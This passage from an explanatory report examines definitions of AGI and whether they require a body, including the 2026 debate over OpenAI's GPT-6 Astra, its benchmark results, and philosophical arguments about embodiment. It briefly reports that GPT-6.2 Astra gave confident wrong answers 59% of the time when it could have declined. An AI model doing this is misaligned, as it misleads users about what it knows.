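A score of 100% means AGI. The definition covers abilities that educated people commonly have, not specialist know-how. Hendrycks and colleagues do not offer it as a guide to how many jobs AI could automate.

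The theory covers more than these ten domains. Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026), in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, compare them with a standard version of the theory that has 16 broad abilities. Six of the 16 have no separate domain: specialist knowledge, smell, touch, the sense of one's own movement, physical coordination and speed of movement. Kevin McGrew, who compiled that version, co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*. Marcus, whose own list three years earlier had included working as a cook, was another co-author.

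Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, avoided the term AGI in his essay "Machines of Loving Grace" (2024) and instead described "powerful AI", which he said would have no body. It would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and could work by itself on tasks that take people days or weeks. It would have the same tools as a person working remotely, including audio, video, a mouse, a keyboard and the internet. It could also control existing robots and laboratory equipment through a computer, and could in theory design more for its own use.

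The remote-worker standard is similar but does not require genius. By this standard, AGI arrives when AI can do any job that a person can do through a computer. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, popularised the idea in *Situational Awareness* (2024), where he predicted a "drop-in remote worker" that would join a company like a new employee working from home.

Even this standard includes some physical work. Some drone pilots and crane operators work from an office and move heavy objects through a computer. An AI that could do every remote job would have to do theirs too, provided somebody supplied the drone or the crane. This requirement is close to Mark Gubrud's 1997 definition of AGI.

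### OpenAI's "economically valuable work"

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". It does not specify whether physical work counts or how to measure "most".

Whether AGI requires a body can depend on whether "most" work is measured by jobs or by pay. Imagine an economy with ten workers. Six do physical jobs for $30,000 a year each, and four do desk jobs for $70,000 each. An AI that outperforms people at all of the desk jobs and none of the physical ones covers 40% of the jobs but 61% of the pay, so it counts as AGI only if "most" refers to pay.

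Morris and colleagues suggest in a footnote that OpenAI probably did not mean to include robots, since it closed its robotics research division in 2021. This is weak evidence, because OpenAI still had a robotics team when it published the charter, and that same year the team trained a robot hand to turn a block in its fingers. The company began to rebuild a robotics team in 2024. Closing or opening a team does not change what the charter means, and a company can believe that AGI will eventually do physical work but decide that software is the quicker way to get there.

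Even the broadest reading of a definition built on economic value leaves out a great deal of physical work, such as the unpaid cooking, cleaning and childcare that parents do for their own families. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object that such a definition treats other kinds of work as less valuable.

### How much would a physical test change the score?

Hendrycks and colleagues give each system a single percentage score, so one can work out how requiring a body would change it. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4 27% and its successor GPT-5, released in August 2025, 57%. Most of the points GPT-5 lost had nothing to do with lacking a body. It got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing long-term memories.

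If each domain is worth one point, GPT-5 has 5.7 points out of 10. Adding two physical domains, such as touch and movement, and giving it zero for both would lower its score to 5.7 out of 12, or 47.5%. Adding all five of the physical abilities that the definition omits, with zero for each, would lower it to 38%.

A tester could also give physical ability more weight. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) uses the same theory of human abilities to score computer models of analogy and metaphor, but it gives half the weight to a sensory and motor domain, based on research suggesting that higher thought is rooted in perception and action. If a physical domain carried half the weight and GPT-5 scored zero on it, GPT-5's overall score would be 28.5%.

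| Domains in the test | GPT-5 | A system with full marks on the original ten and zero on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| The original ten | 57% | 100% |
| Two physical domains added | 47.5% | 83% |
| Five physical domains added | 38% | 67% |
| One physical domain added, worth half the total | 28.5% | 50% |

The right-hand column shows the more important effect. Since AGI requires a score of 100%, adding even one domain that needs a body would rule out every disembodied system, however good it was at everything else.

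These calculations are only illustrative, because nobody tested GPT-5 on the extra domains. The assumed score of zero may be too low. Language models have already directed a humanoid robot, so a model with access to one might score some points.

The 57% is also out of date as a measure of what AI can do. In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and a month later Jolakoski and colleagues still used GPT-5's results to represent the most advanced AI. The research group Epoch AI rates models on a different scale, which combines many benchmarks. It gives GPT-5 a score of 150 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, a score of 162. Companies have released stronger models since.

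### Robot control in DeepMind's 2026 list

Google DeepMind's position has become less clear since 2023. In a 2026 paper on measuring progress towards AGI, Burnell and colleagues sort the abilities they think a generally intelligent system should have into ten faculties. One faculty, "generation", covers producing outputs of any kind. It includes motor control ("the ability to control a body or robotic actuators") as well as writing, speech and operating a computer. Morris, Legg and Allan Dafoe worked on both this paper and *Levels of AGI*, which excluded physical tasks.

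Taken literally, the new list makes robot control part of general intelligence, but the effect depends on how testers combine the results. Burnell and colleagues want to compare AI with people on each faculty as a whole, but they do not specify how to calculate a faculty's score. If testers average the tasks, a system that writes and speaks superbly could beat most people at generation without being able to move an arm. The same system could not beat them if testers required a good result on every ability.

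A system can also control a body without having one of its own. Testers could temporarily connect a system that runs on servers to a robot arm and see whether it can stack blocks. If it passed, it would have shown motor control, and after the test it could return to work that doesn't need a body, such as answering emails.

Burnell and colleagues are more cautious about the senses. Their detailed list includes moving a hand, but for now it leaves out touch, smell and the perception of temperature. They acknowledge that these senses would help a system to cook or manufacture things, but consider their importance for intelligence unclear.

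### Why leave physical ability out?

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that common definitions of AGI dropped physical tasks once it became obvious that machines would keep struggling with them. The term came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and then whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. The difficulty with physical tasks is an example of Moravec's paradox, an observation from 1988 that things people find easy are often hard for machines, and the reverse. For instance, a computer can do enormous calculations, but most robots struggle to fold laundry.

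Her account fits *Levels of AGI*, which gives the slow progress of robots as one reason for its third principle. It fits some other definitions less well. Turing separated the body from the mind in 1950, when hardly anyone had tried to build an intelligent robot. Legg and Hutter ignored bodies because they wanted a formula for every possible agent. Wozniak proposed his coffee test in 2010, long after researchers had noticed the paradox.

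Where Mitchell is right, the change is open to the complaint that it brings AGI closer without any improvement in AI systems. Dropping physical tasks from a definition because robots are bad at them is like removing the hardest questions from an exam, which lets more candidates pass without learning anything more.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues criticise the exclusion of physical tasks in *Levels of AGI* more broadly. They call it "an unexplained choice" and argue that physical tasks seem no harder to turn into tests than non-physical ones. Making coffee, for example, is easier to mark than writing a good novel. In their view, ranking the mental above the physical is a judgement about which tasks are valuable, and it can influence which systems people build and how those systems affect society. A laboratory trying to build AGI has less reason to spend money on robots if robots don't count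 towards that goal.

Morris and colleagues gave two reasons for leaving out physical tasks: most existing definitions concentrate on non-physical tasks, and machines' physical abilities lag behind their other abilities. Neither reason explains why physical tasks should matter less. The first only reports what other people do, and the second invites the complaint that the test omits what machines do badly. The exclusion also conflicts somewhat with another of their six principles, that tests should use tasks people value in real life, since many people would value a machine that could cook and clean.

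Hendrycks and colleagues have a better answer, which is to leave out movement and touch because they want to test what a mind can do, not "the quality of its actuators or sensors". Someone who loses the use of their hands can no longer make coffee but has not become less intelligent. A physical test also measures software and hardware together. The same program might pass the coffee test with one robot hand and drop the mug with another, and the result would not show whether the program or the hand caused the failure.

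Their line between the mind and its equipment is less clear than it sounds. Seeing and hearing also depend on sensors, yet they make up a fifth of the score, while touch earns no points. The speed domain includes moving a mouse pointer quickly and accurately, which takes some motor control. Working out how to close a hand around a wet glass is also a software problem, however good the motors are, and Burnell and colleagues class motor control as cognitive for this or a similar reason. The argument justifies leaving out the strength of a robot's arm, but it is a weaker reason to leave out the skill of using one.

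Hendrycks and colleagues took their ten domains from psychology, which only partly guards against choosing domains to suit today's AI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a framework for judging claims about AGI, credits them for this choice because nobody can narrow the domains after seeing a system's results without openly revising the definition. But the framework separates the origin of the psychological theory from later decisions about how to adapt it to AI. Leaving out touch and movement was one of those later decisions, and the theory did not require it.

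Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think every definition of AGI depends on somebody's idea of what is worth building, and they want whoever proposes one to say so. They do not claim that a definition should include a body. Wozniak's coffee test also depends on such an idea, because it uses a chore from an average American home. A robot that could cook for a family over an open fire might fail the test if it had never seen a coffee machine.

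## Do today's strongest models count as AGI?

Today's strongest models count as AGI under a few loose definitions. Under most of the others, they either fall short or have not been properly tested, and their lack of a body is rarely the only reason. The question became a public dispute in September 2026, when OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model and two well-known executives linked it to AGI.

### The claims about GPT-6 Astra

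Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, closed the press briefing for the launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September by welcoming reporters to "the AGI era". According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived".

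The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), which compares Astra with tests that researchers have proposed over the years, says that neither man defined AGI. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) instead reports that Brockman used the definition in OpenAI's charter, which it gives as "systems generally smarter than humans". But the charter's definition is about economically valuable work. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) makes clear that the quoted phrase is a separate OpenAI definition.

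Brockman's words fit the AGI Society's account better. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he called AGI a "blurry thing" and said OpenAI had once expected a single moment that everyone would recognise. He now thought Astra, the model before it or the one after it would cross most people's threshold for AGI.

On a podcast in March, Huang defined AGI as the ability to create a $1 billion company, but he did not mention this definition in September, as Roytburg notes in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (2026). Nobody has shown that Astra can build such a company. In a much smaller experiment, an AI running a shop in San Francisco fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave too readily and lost $62,000 in four months, according to Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* ("GPT-6 is already so strong, so why do we still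 refuse to call it AGI?", 2026).

Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February and sold it the chips that trained Astra, so Huang had a commercial reason to make the claim. The claim may still be true, but his interest in it is a reason to want better evidence than his word.

OpenAI's leaders also disagreed with one another. Huxiu reports that within about ten days, Brockman spoke of the AGI era, chief executive Sam Altman said the company was not quite there, and chief research officer Mark Chen said it was 80% of the way. Altman expected to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. He had also dismissed AGI on a podcast as an "irrelevant marketing term".

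### The AGI clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft

Until April 2026, an official announcement of AGI could have changed who had rights to OpenAI's technology. Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019 and later received an exclusive commercial licence to its models. OpenAI insisted on a clause under which Microsoft would lose its rights to whatever came afterwards if OpenAI's board declared that the company had achieved AGI. OpenAI had begun as a non-profit that promised to make AGI benefit everyone, and the clause was meant to stop one company from owning AGI.

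The contract did not define AGI. According to Huxiu, the companies added a second trigger in 2023, which required a system that could generate around $100 billion in profits. This had little to do with general intelligence or having a body, since a program that could only trade shares well might have met the condition and a robot that could do any household chore might not have.

In October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised and Microsoft took a stake of about 27%, the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to confirm any declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved AGI. They said jointly in February 2026 that the definition and the procedure had not changed. Two months later they replaced the AGI trigger with fixed dates. Microsoft's licence now runs until 2032 and its share of OpenAI's revenue until 2030, whether or not OpenAI declares AGI.

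At the Astra briefing, a reporter asked Brockman whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI. He replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Six months earlier, a formal declaration would have sent the question to the expert panel. This does not show why the companies changed the contract, but OpenAI can now talk about reaching AGI without having to prove it to anyone.

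### Two scores on ARC-AGI-3

Much of the excitement about Astra came from its results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small abstract computer games run by the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation. Players aren't told the rules or the goal, so they have to work out both by exploring, and then plan their moves. People can solve all of the games.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two best scores for the model, 62.7% and 99.9%. The scores differ because of the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. ARC Prize's standard harness works the same way for every company's models, and a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so Astra can reuse its earlier work.

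ARC Prize also tested Astra at six reasoning settings. With the standard harness, its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. With the adapter, they stayed between 96.7% and 99.9%, even with reasoning set to "none". Keeping track of earlier work evidently mattered more than thinking longer about each move.

The adapter is arguably the fairer way to compare Astra with a person, because people don't lose their train of thought between moves. The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrects a mistake in the site's own coverage, which compared Astra's 99.9% with the adapter to the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% with the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which is still a very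 large improvement.

Astra also learned the games quickly. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and recorded the median number of actions among those who completed each level. With the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than machines, even after machines could solve the games.

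To keep track of a game, Astra invented its own shorthand, such as "retract10 to2" for one planned move. Huxiu points out that the model does not retain this notation afterwards and so cannot build on it in the next task. A person would presumably be better at these games after playing 50 of them.

Before Astra's release, ARC Prize warned that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI, and it repeated afterwards that it was "not claiming that it is AGI". The games in its test have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most of life. The foundation's definition of AGI is also much broader than its test. It says AGI should be able to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can, which taken literally includes physical skills such as riding a bicycle.

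### Work that needs only a computer

The remote-worker standard doesn't require a body, so a system that fails it must fail for some other reason. The closest thing to a direct test of this standard is the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025). AI agents attempt real freelance projects that professionals have already done for pay, and the index measures how often the agent's result is at least as good as the professional's.

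In October 2025 the best agent managed this on 2.5% of projects. Thirteen months later Anthropic (2026), in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for GPT-6 Astra. This is a large improvement, but both models still fell short on most projects.

These percentages don't directly measure the share of remote work that AI can do. Many remote jobs involve dealing with the same colleagues and customers for years, which may be harder for AI than a freelance project with a brief and an end. But 100% is a higher bar than it sounds, because a second professional doing the same projects would probably also produce some worse results than the first.

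Operating ordinary software is no longer the main obstacle. According to OpenAI, Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and took roughly 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took roughly 75 minutes. Brockman told reporters that Astra could fill in forms and move through spreadsheets, often at superhuman speed.

Reliability is a bigger problem. Huxiu reports that Astra could work independently for 12 hours at a 50% success rate, but for only 70 minutes at 80%. Few employers would keep someone who failed at half their assignments. Even successful tasks can need a lot of supervision. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg that GPT-5.6 moved his old iTunes playlists to Spotify, but he had to watch over it for three hours.

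OpenAI published no result for Astra on GDPval, its own benchmark of economically valuable tasks. An EconoTimes (2026) article on Astra's test scores concludes that whether the model meets the definition in OpenAI's charter remains open. The Remote Labor Index suggests that Astra does not meet it, at least if "most economically valuable work" includes most of what freelancers do.

OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, which roughly ties Claude Fable 5.2's record of 174 on Epoch AI's combined scale. GPT-6 Astra scored 169. Reliability is still a problem. Artificial Analysis (2026) found in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* that when GPT-6.2 Astra could not answer a factual question correctly, it gave a wrong answer 59% of the time instead of declining to answer.

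### Coffee, a degree and a job

The AGI Society's survey includes three tests with physical tasks: Wozniak's coffee test (making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen), the robot student test (attending a university) and Nilsson's employment test (holding a job). The results it collects for Astra cover reasoning, browsing, computer use, software engineering, cybersecurity, science and professional work, but none involves these three tasks. The society also notes that nobody has directly evaluated Astra on some of the abilities researchers have proposed.

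Even for tests without a physical part, the evidence is sometimes indirect. The society relies on results from earlier GPT models for both the Turing test and the Lovelace test, in which a machine must create something that its designers cannot explain from the way they built it.

The society also warns against crediting Astra with the work of other systems. Within days of the launch, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations that describe flowing liquids and gases. Astra's part was to put the proof into a form that a computer could check, so the proof is evidence of what OpenAI's systems can do together rather than what Astra can do alone.

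For a more recent test, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, chose ten very different tasks and agreed that completing at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. The tasks include following a film well enough to laugh at the right moments, mastering a new video game within hours and writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay. None is physical, although Marcus's 2022 list had included working as a cook.

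Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* argues that several of the ten tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI. That seems fair, because very few well-educated adults could write an Oscar-calibre screenplay, and we don't conclude that the rest lack general intelligence.

### What researchers disagree about

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks AGI arrived years before Astra. He told Musser that "we got AGI when we started to have language", and he made the same case in a 2023 essay with the computer scientist Peter Norvig. He argues that a model has to learn a great deal about the world, as well as grammar, to predict the next word in any text, and that people can then ask it to do an open-ended range of things. In his view, the first large language models were general, though barely articulate, unlike a pocket calculator, which is superhuman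 but narrow.

People can lose language and still reason. After brain damage, some can no longer speak or understand words but can still do mathematics and play chess. Agüera y Arcas replies that language and reasoning are not so cleanly separated in language models. He may be right, but his definition concerns only the range of tasks a system can attempt. Most other definitions also require the system to do those tasks about as well as a person.

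Ben Goertzel, who has been using Astra, told Musser that it does only things he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. The first objection is odd, since a system that could do everything Goertzel can do at a computer would meet several definitions of AGI. The second is more serious, though OpenAI's unreleased model makes it harder to believe that AI in general lacks creativity.

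Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, objects to how much data models need. He thinks a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person, would have read far less and would still learn and reason better. This demanding standard concerns how a system acquires its abilities, so a model that could do every job in the world would still fail it if its training had used most of the internet.

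Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Marcus and his co-authors had already argued in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that good performance on individual tasks, even open problems in mathematics, is not enough to show general intelligence. His test with Brundage also measures performance on tasks, but it is a better guide than a single benchmark because the tasks have little in common.

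Asked whether AGI would have to learn continuously, Brockman told Stratechery that a system had to be able to learn from its users and adapt to them, but that whether it stored memories in its weights or wrote them in a scratchpad was a detail. Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 partly support him, because better record-keeping outside the weights made an enormous difference. But the record has to carry over from one task to the next before it can replace the experience that a human employee builds up over years.

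### Verdicts by definition

The table applies the main definitions and tests to the strongest models of late 2026. "Not tested" means nobody has run the whole test. In those rows, the last column gives the most likely obstacles.

| Definition or test | Verdict | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Turing's typed test | Met in some versions | Nothing, in those versions |
| Generality through language | Met | Nothing |
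| Competent AGI: matches the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks | Not tested | Reliability and learning |
| Well-educated adult, scored on ten domains | Not met by GPT-5; newer models not tested | Memory |
| Any skill a person can learn, as efficiently | Not tested beyond games | Lasting learning, and a body for physical skills |
| Remote-worker standard | Not met | Reliability |
| Powerful AI, able to work alone for days or weeks | Not met by GPT-6 Astra | Reliability on long tasks |
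| Most economically valuable work | Not tested | Reliability, and a body if physical work counts |
| Eight of ten varied tasks | Not tested | Reliability and exceptional creative skill |
| Coffee test | Not tested | Only a body and the skill to use it |
| Robot student test | Not tested | A body on campus, and memory over several years |
| Employment test, for all jobs | Not met | A body, reliability and learning |
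| Total Turing Test | Not met | A body and humanlike behaviour |

Competent AGI may be the easiest of the unmet standards, because a system only has to equal the median skilled adult on most tasks. Nobody has agreed on a full list of cognitive tasks, so there is no way to count how many a system can do. The best result on the Remote Labor Index is below half, which is some evidence that today's models don't meet the standard, but its projects are probably harder than a skilled adult's average daily task.

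The result from the ten-domain test is the most out of date. Companies have since given their models better ways of keeping notes, which might help with the long-term memory that Hendrycks and colleagues found lacking in GPT-5. But a model that is weak in even one domain would still not count as AGI on this test.

The coffee test is the only one where the lack of a body seems to be the sole obstacle, since a language model can already recognise a coffee machine in a photograph and list the steps for using it. In the other tests with a physical part, a perfect robot body would still leave other obstacles. Astra, for example, would still be the same model that fell short on four out of five freelance projects.

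## Does general intelligence need a body?

Reasoning probably doesn't need a body, since AI systems that have never had one now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for over a century. It is harder to say whether a system can learn about the physical world without a body. These AI systems learned largely from text and pictures made by people, who do have bodies, and they still make odd mistakes about what they see.

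Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether a system needs a body to understand a joke or plan a journey. This question is separate from whether a definition of AGI should include physical tasks such as carrying a mattress upstairs, which require some kind of body.

### Three claims about bodies

"Intelligence needs a body" can mean that a mind without a body can't be intelligent, however clever its answers look. It can also mean that a mind can only learn to be intelligent through a body, though it might manage without one later. The weakest version, which few people dispute, is that a body is useful because some things are easier to learn by handling them.

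In 1995 a stroke left Jean-Dominique Bauby, a French magazine editor, unable to move much except his left eyelid. He dictated a memoir by blinking while an assistant recited the alphabet. His case counts against the idea that thinking requires a body that can act. It doesn't show that he could have learned to think without one, because he had spent 43 years walking, eating and talking.

The three claims have different consequences for AI. If a mind without a body can't be intelligent, no system that runs only on servers will be AGI. If intelligence only has to be learned through a body, engineers could train a model in a robot and then copy its weights to a data centre, where it would no longer need the robot. If a body is merely useful, engineers can weigh its benefit against the price of the robot.

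### The case for a body

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at Berkeley, made the best-known early case that general intelligence needs a body in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). Most AI researchers were then trying to write down human knowledge as facts and rules. Dreyfus thought everyday competence was mostly know-how, which people don't store as rules. A cyclist can't state the rules for staying upright, and someone at a party knows how close to stand to a stranger without measuring. If a programmer wrote rules for how close to stand, the machine would need more rules for when to apply them, then more rules for when to apply those, and so on. Dreyfus argued that people avoid this regress because their bodies and needs make some things in a situation matter to them and the rest easy to ignore.

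Part of this argument doesn't apply to language models, because they learn from examples and don't need anyone to write their rules. In the 1992 edition of his book, Dreyfus accepted that neural networks could avoid the problem with rules, but he doubted that a network would generalise from its experience as people do unless it shared their needs and had a humanlike body. He may have been right, but a system could generalise differently from people and still be good at most tasks.

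Stevan Harnad, who proposed the Total Turing Test, was more concerned with meaning. In "The Symbol Grounding Problem" (1990), he imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Each definition leads only to more definitions, so the learner never gets from the symbols to the things they stand for. A computer that only handles symbols would be in the same position. As a remedy, Harnad and others proposed that a symbol such as "RED" has to be connected to seeing red, and "WATER" to sensory contact with water, as the philosopher David Chalmers summarises in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2024).

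Harnad described how this might work. The system stores sensory impressions, learns which features distinguish horses from everything else, and attaches the word "horse" to whatever has those features. It learns the word "stripes" the same way. It can then learn the word "zebra" from the description "a horse with stripes" and recognise a zebra the first time it sees one.

If a few words tied to the senses can support a large vocabulary learned from descriptions, as the zebra example suggests, a system needs some sensory contact with the world, but perhaps not much, and not necessarily arms or legs. Many current models already have some such contact because they take in photographs as well as text.

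Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, thought AI researchers should have started with sensing and movement rather than reasoning. His argument in *Intelligence Without Representation* was partly about evolution. The abilities to sense, move and survive took about 3.5 billion years to evolve, while people have had expert knowledge for a few thousand years at most. He inferred that seeing and moving were the hard part, and that reasoning would be fairly simple to add. He called mobility, sharp vision and survival skills "a necessary basis for the development of true intelligence".

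Brooks also built robots to show what he meant. Each of the "Creatures" described in *Intelligence Without Representation* (1991) had several layers of control that connected sensing directly to action. One robot's bottom layer kept it from hitting things, the next made it wander, and a third sent it towards distant places. The layers did not share a central map or plan. The robots worked unsupervised in ordinary offices.

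The philosopher David Kirsh replied to Brooks in "Today the Earwig, Tomorrow Man?" (1991). He accepted that a creature could do a good deal without concepts, but thought much of what people do depends on them. Since then, AI has developed in almost the opposite order to the one Brooks recommended. Software became good at essays and algebra while robots still had trouble with stairs and cupboards. This doesn't entirely refute Brooks, because the software learned from the writing of people, who are themselves products of 3.5 billion years of evolution.

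Tan and Jaiswal (2023), in *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment*, concede that AI can match people at many individual skills without a body, but argue that AGI "cannot emerge" without one. They first argue that general-purpose robots are probably the most common reason for wanting AGI, and that such robots need physical skills. This argument, which they admit is perhaps their least interesting, comes close to assuming that AGI has to be a robot.

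They next argue that even abstract plans depend on physical facts. A system can't plan a route through a building without knowing about headroom and how much weight the floor will bear, and the best route for a child-sized robot may be impossible for one the size of a truck. They also argue that language leaves out too much. If someone asks whether a banana is ripe enough to eat, any explanation ultimately depends on people having eaten bananas of a similar colour without harm.

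That is true, but someone can answer the question without having eaten the bananas. Someone who is allergic to bananas can learn from others which ones are ripe. An architect can look up how much weight a floor will bear without having stood on one that collapsed. Tan and Jaiswal show that somebody must have had physical experience, but not that every intelligent system needs its own.

They also predict that most discerning researchers won't be fully convinced by a claim of AGI until a robot has coped with the uncontrolled real world for a long time. This may be right, but it is a prediction about what would persuade people. In the dispute over GPT-6 Astra, Ben Goertzel and Joscha Bach raised objections that had nothing to do with its lack of a body.

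The workshop report *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026) offers a similar hypothesis, that a body is "necessary (but not necessarily sufficient)" for general intelligence. The workshop brought together neuroscientists, engineers and AI researchers in August 2025. The report's main evidence is that every agreed example of an intelligent agent has a body. It also describes a continuum from the complex behaviour of animals such as chimpanzees to that of people. One participant, the biologist Bing Brunton, added that a brain can sense the world and act on it only through its body.

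The fact that every known example of general intelligence has a body doesn't show that AGI needs one. Those examples also all eat and are made of cells, and nobody concludes that AGI must eat or be made of cells. Similarly, every animal that flies under its own power flaps its wings, but aeroplanes fly without flapping theirs.

Another participant, the neuroscientist Joe Paton, asked how a language model could grasp the word "grasp" if it had never grasped anything. Christopher Kanan, a computer scientist, proposed dropping the term AGI because people use it for two things. One is software like the ship's computer in *Star Trek*, which can answer almost any question and act through other programs. Kanan thinks companies are already building this. The other is humanlike AI with its own goals, which he thinks would need to learn continually and have "some form of embodiment".

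### LeCun's four-year-old and his rats

Yann LeCun, who left his job as Meta's chief AI scientist in 2025, is probably the most prominent critic of relying on language models. His new company, AMI, is developing "world models", which are meant to learn how the physical world behaves. According to Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026), he argued at a Paris conference in July 2026 that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online.

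LeCun published the arithmetic behind this comparison in 2024. He assumed that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds. The two optic nerves have about a million fibres each, and he assumed that each fibre carries 10 bytes a second, for a total of 20 million bytes a second. For the language model, he assumed 10 trillion tokens of training text at two bytes each.

- Child: 57.6 million seconds × 20 million bytes per second ≈ 1,150 trillion bytes
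- Model: 10 trillion tokens × 2 bytes = 20 trillion bytes

On these figures the child has taken in about 58 times as much data as the model, which LeCun rounded to 50.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. In later talks LeCun estimated that each nerve fibre carries about one byte a second, which cuts the child's total to 115 trillion bytes. Training sets have also grown. The Chinese company Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models (2025) on 36 trillion tokens, or 72 trillion bytes at two bytes each. With both changes, the child's total is only 1.6 times the models'.

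A byte of visual data also tends to be less informative than a byte of text. An hour spent looking at a bedroom wall supplies billions of bytes and very few facts, whereas people write things down because they think them worth knowing. LeCun regards the repetition in visual data as an advantage because it lets a system learn by predicting what it will see next. But children who are blind from birth receive almost none of this data and still grow up to be intelligent, so the quantity of visual data can't explain human intelligence.

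Even if LeCun's figures are right, they support learning from video, which a system in a data centre can do without a body. Tan and Jaiswal point out that his papers on world models hardly mention embodiment. A body becomes more relevant when LeCun explains what a world model is for. O'Brien (2026) reports in *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* that LeCun told a podcast it lets an agent "predict the consequences of its own actions". A video of a cup falling off a table shows what happened when somebody else pushed it. To learn what its own push would do, a system needs records of actions as well as pictures, though those records could come from another robot or a simulator.

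LeCun also makes his case by comparing AI with animals. He has often said that AI is less capable than a house cat. In July 2026 he said that no robot understands the physical world as well as a rat does, according to Karmi (2026) in *الذكاء الاصطناعي 'ليس ذكياً' ، فما هو التالي في الذكاء الاصطناعي؟* ("AI 'is not intelligent', so what comes next in AI?"), an Arabic version of a BBC interview. A rat has no language, so its understanding must come from something other than language. LeCun concluded that systems such as ChatGPT and Claude are useful but are not a route to human or even animal intelligence, because their designers did not build them to handle real-world data.

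The comparison with a rat is good evidence that fluency in language doesn't automatically bring physical understanding. It is equally good evidence that the two abilities can exist separately, because a rat understands the physical world without language. The robots in the comparison already have bodies, so if they understand the world less well than a rat, they must lack something else.

| Who | What they claim | What kind of body or senses would do |
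|---|---|---|
| Dreyfus | Humanlike intelligence needs a body | A humanlike body, with human needs |
| Harnad | Symbols mean nothing to a system without sensory contact with the world | Senses; his Total Turing Test also requires a robot |
| Brooks | Intelligence has to develop through a body | A robot in the real world |
| Tan and Jaiswal | AGI can't emerge without a body | A physical or virtual body |
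| Fellous and colleagues | A body is necessary, as a hypothesis | A physical or simulated body |
| LeCun | Intelligence needs rich sensory data, and a body is useful | Video, plus some way to learn the results of actions |

Some people who argue that general intelligence needs a body are much less opposed to server-bound AGI than they first appear, because a simulated body is software and can run in the same data centre as the model that controls it. A system that learned to walk and stack blocks in a simulated world would meet Tan and Jaiswal's definition of embodiment without touching a physical object. The same system would be disembodied under the narrower definition of Dai and colleagues, which requires a real body.

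The computer scientist Oren Etzioni replied to Brooks in *Intelligence without Robots* (1993), arguing that robots were neither necessary nor sufficient as a basis for AI research. Researchers could instead study complete agents inside real software, such as operating systems and databases, where experiments would be cheaper and need less specialist skill. Unlike a simulation, an operating system is a real environment, and an agent that deletes the wrong file there destroys real data. Today's coding agents are close to what he had in mind.

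### Would a body give a machine understanding?

In "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980), the philosopher John Searle described a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook in English. People pass Chinese questions into the room. He looks up the shapes in the book, copies out the shapes it prescribes and passes them back. The answers are so good that the people outside think they are writing to a Chinese speaker, but the man understands none of the Chinese. Searle concluded that a computer doesn't understand a language merely by running a program, since it too only follows rules about symbols.

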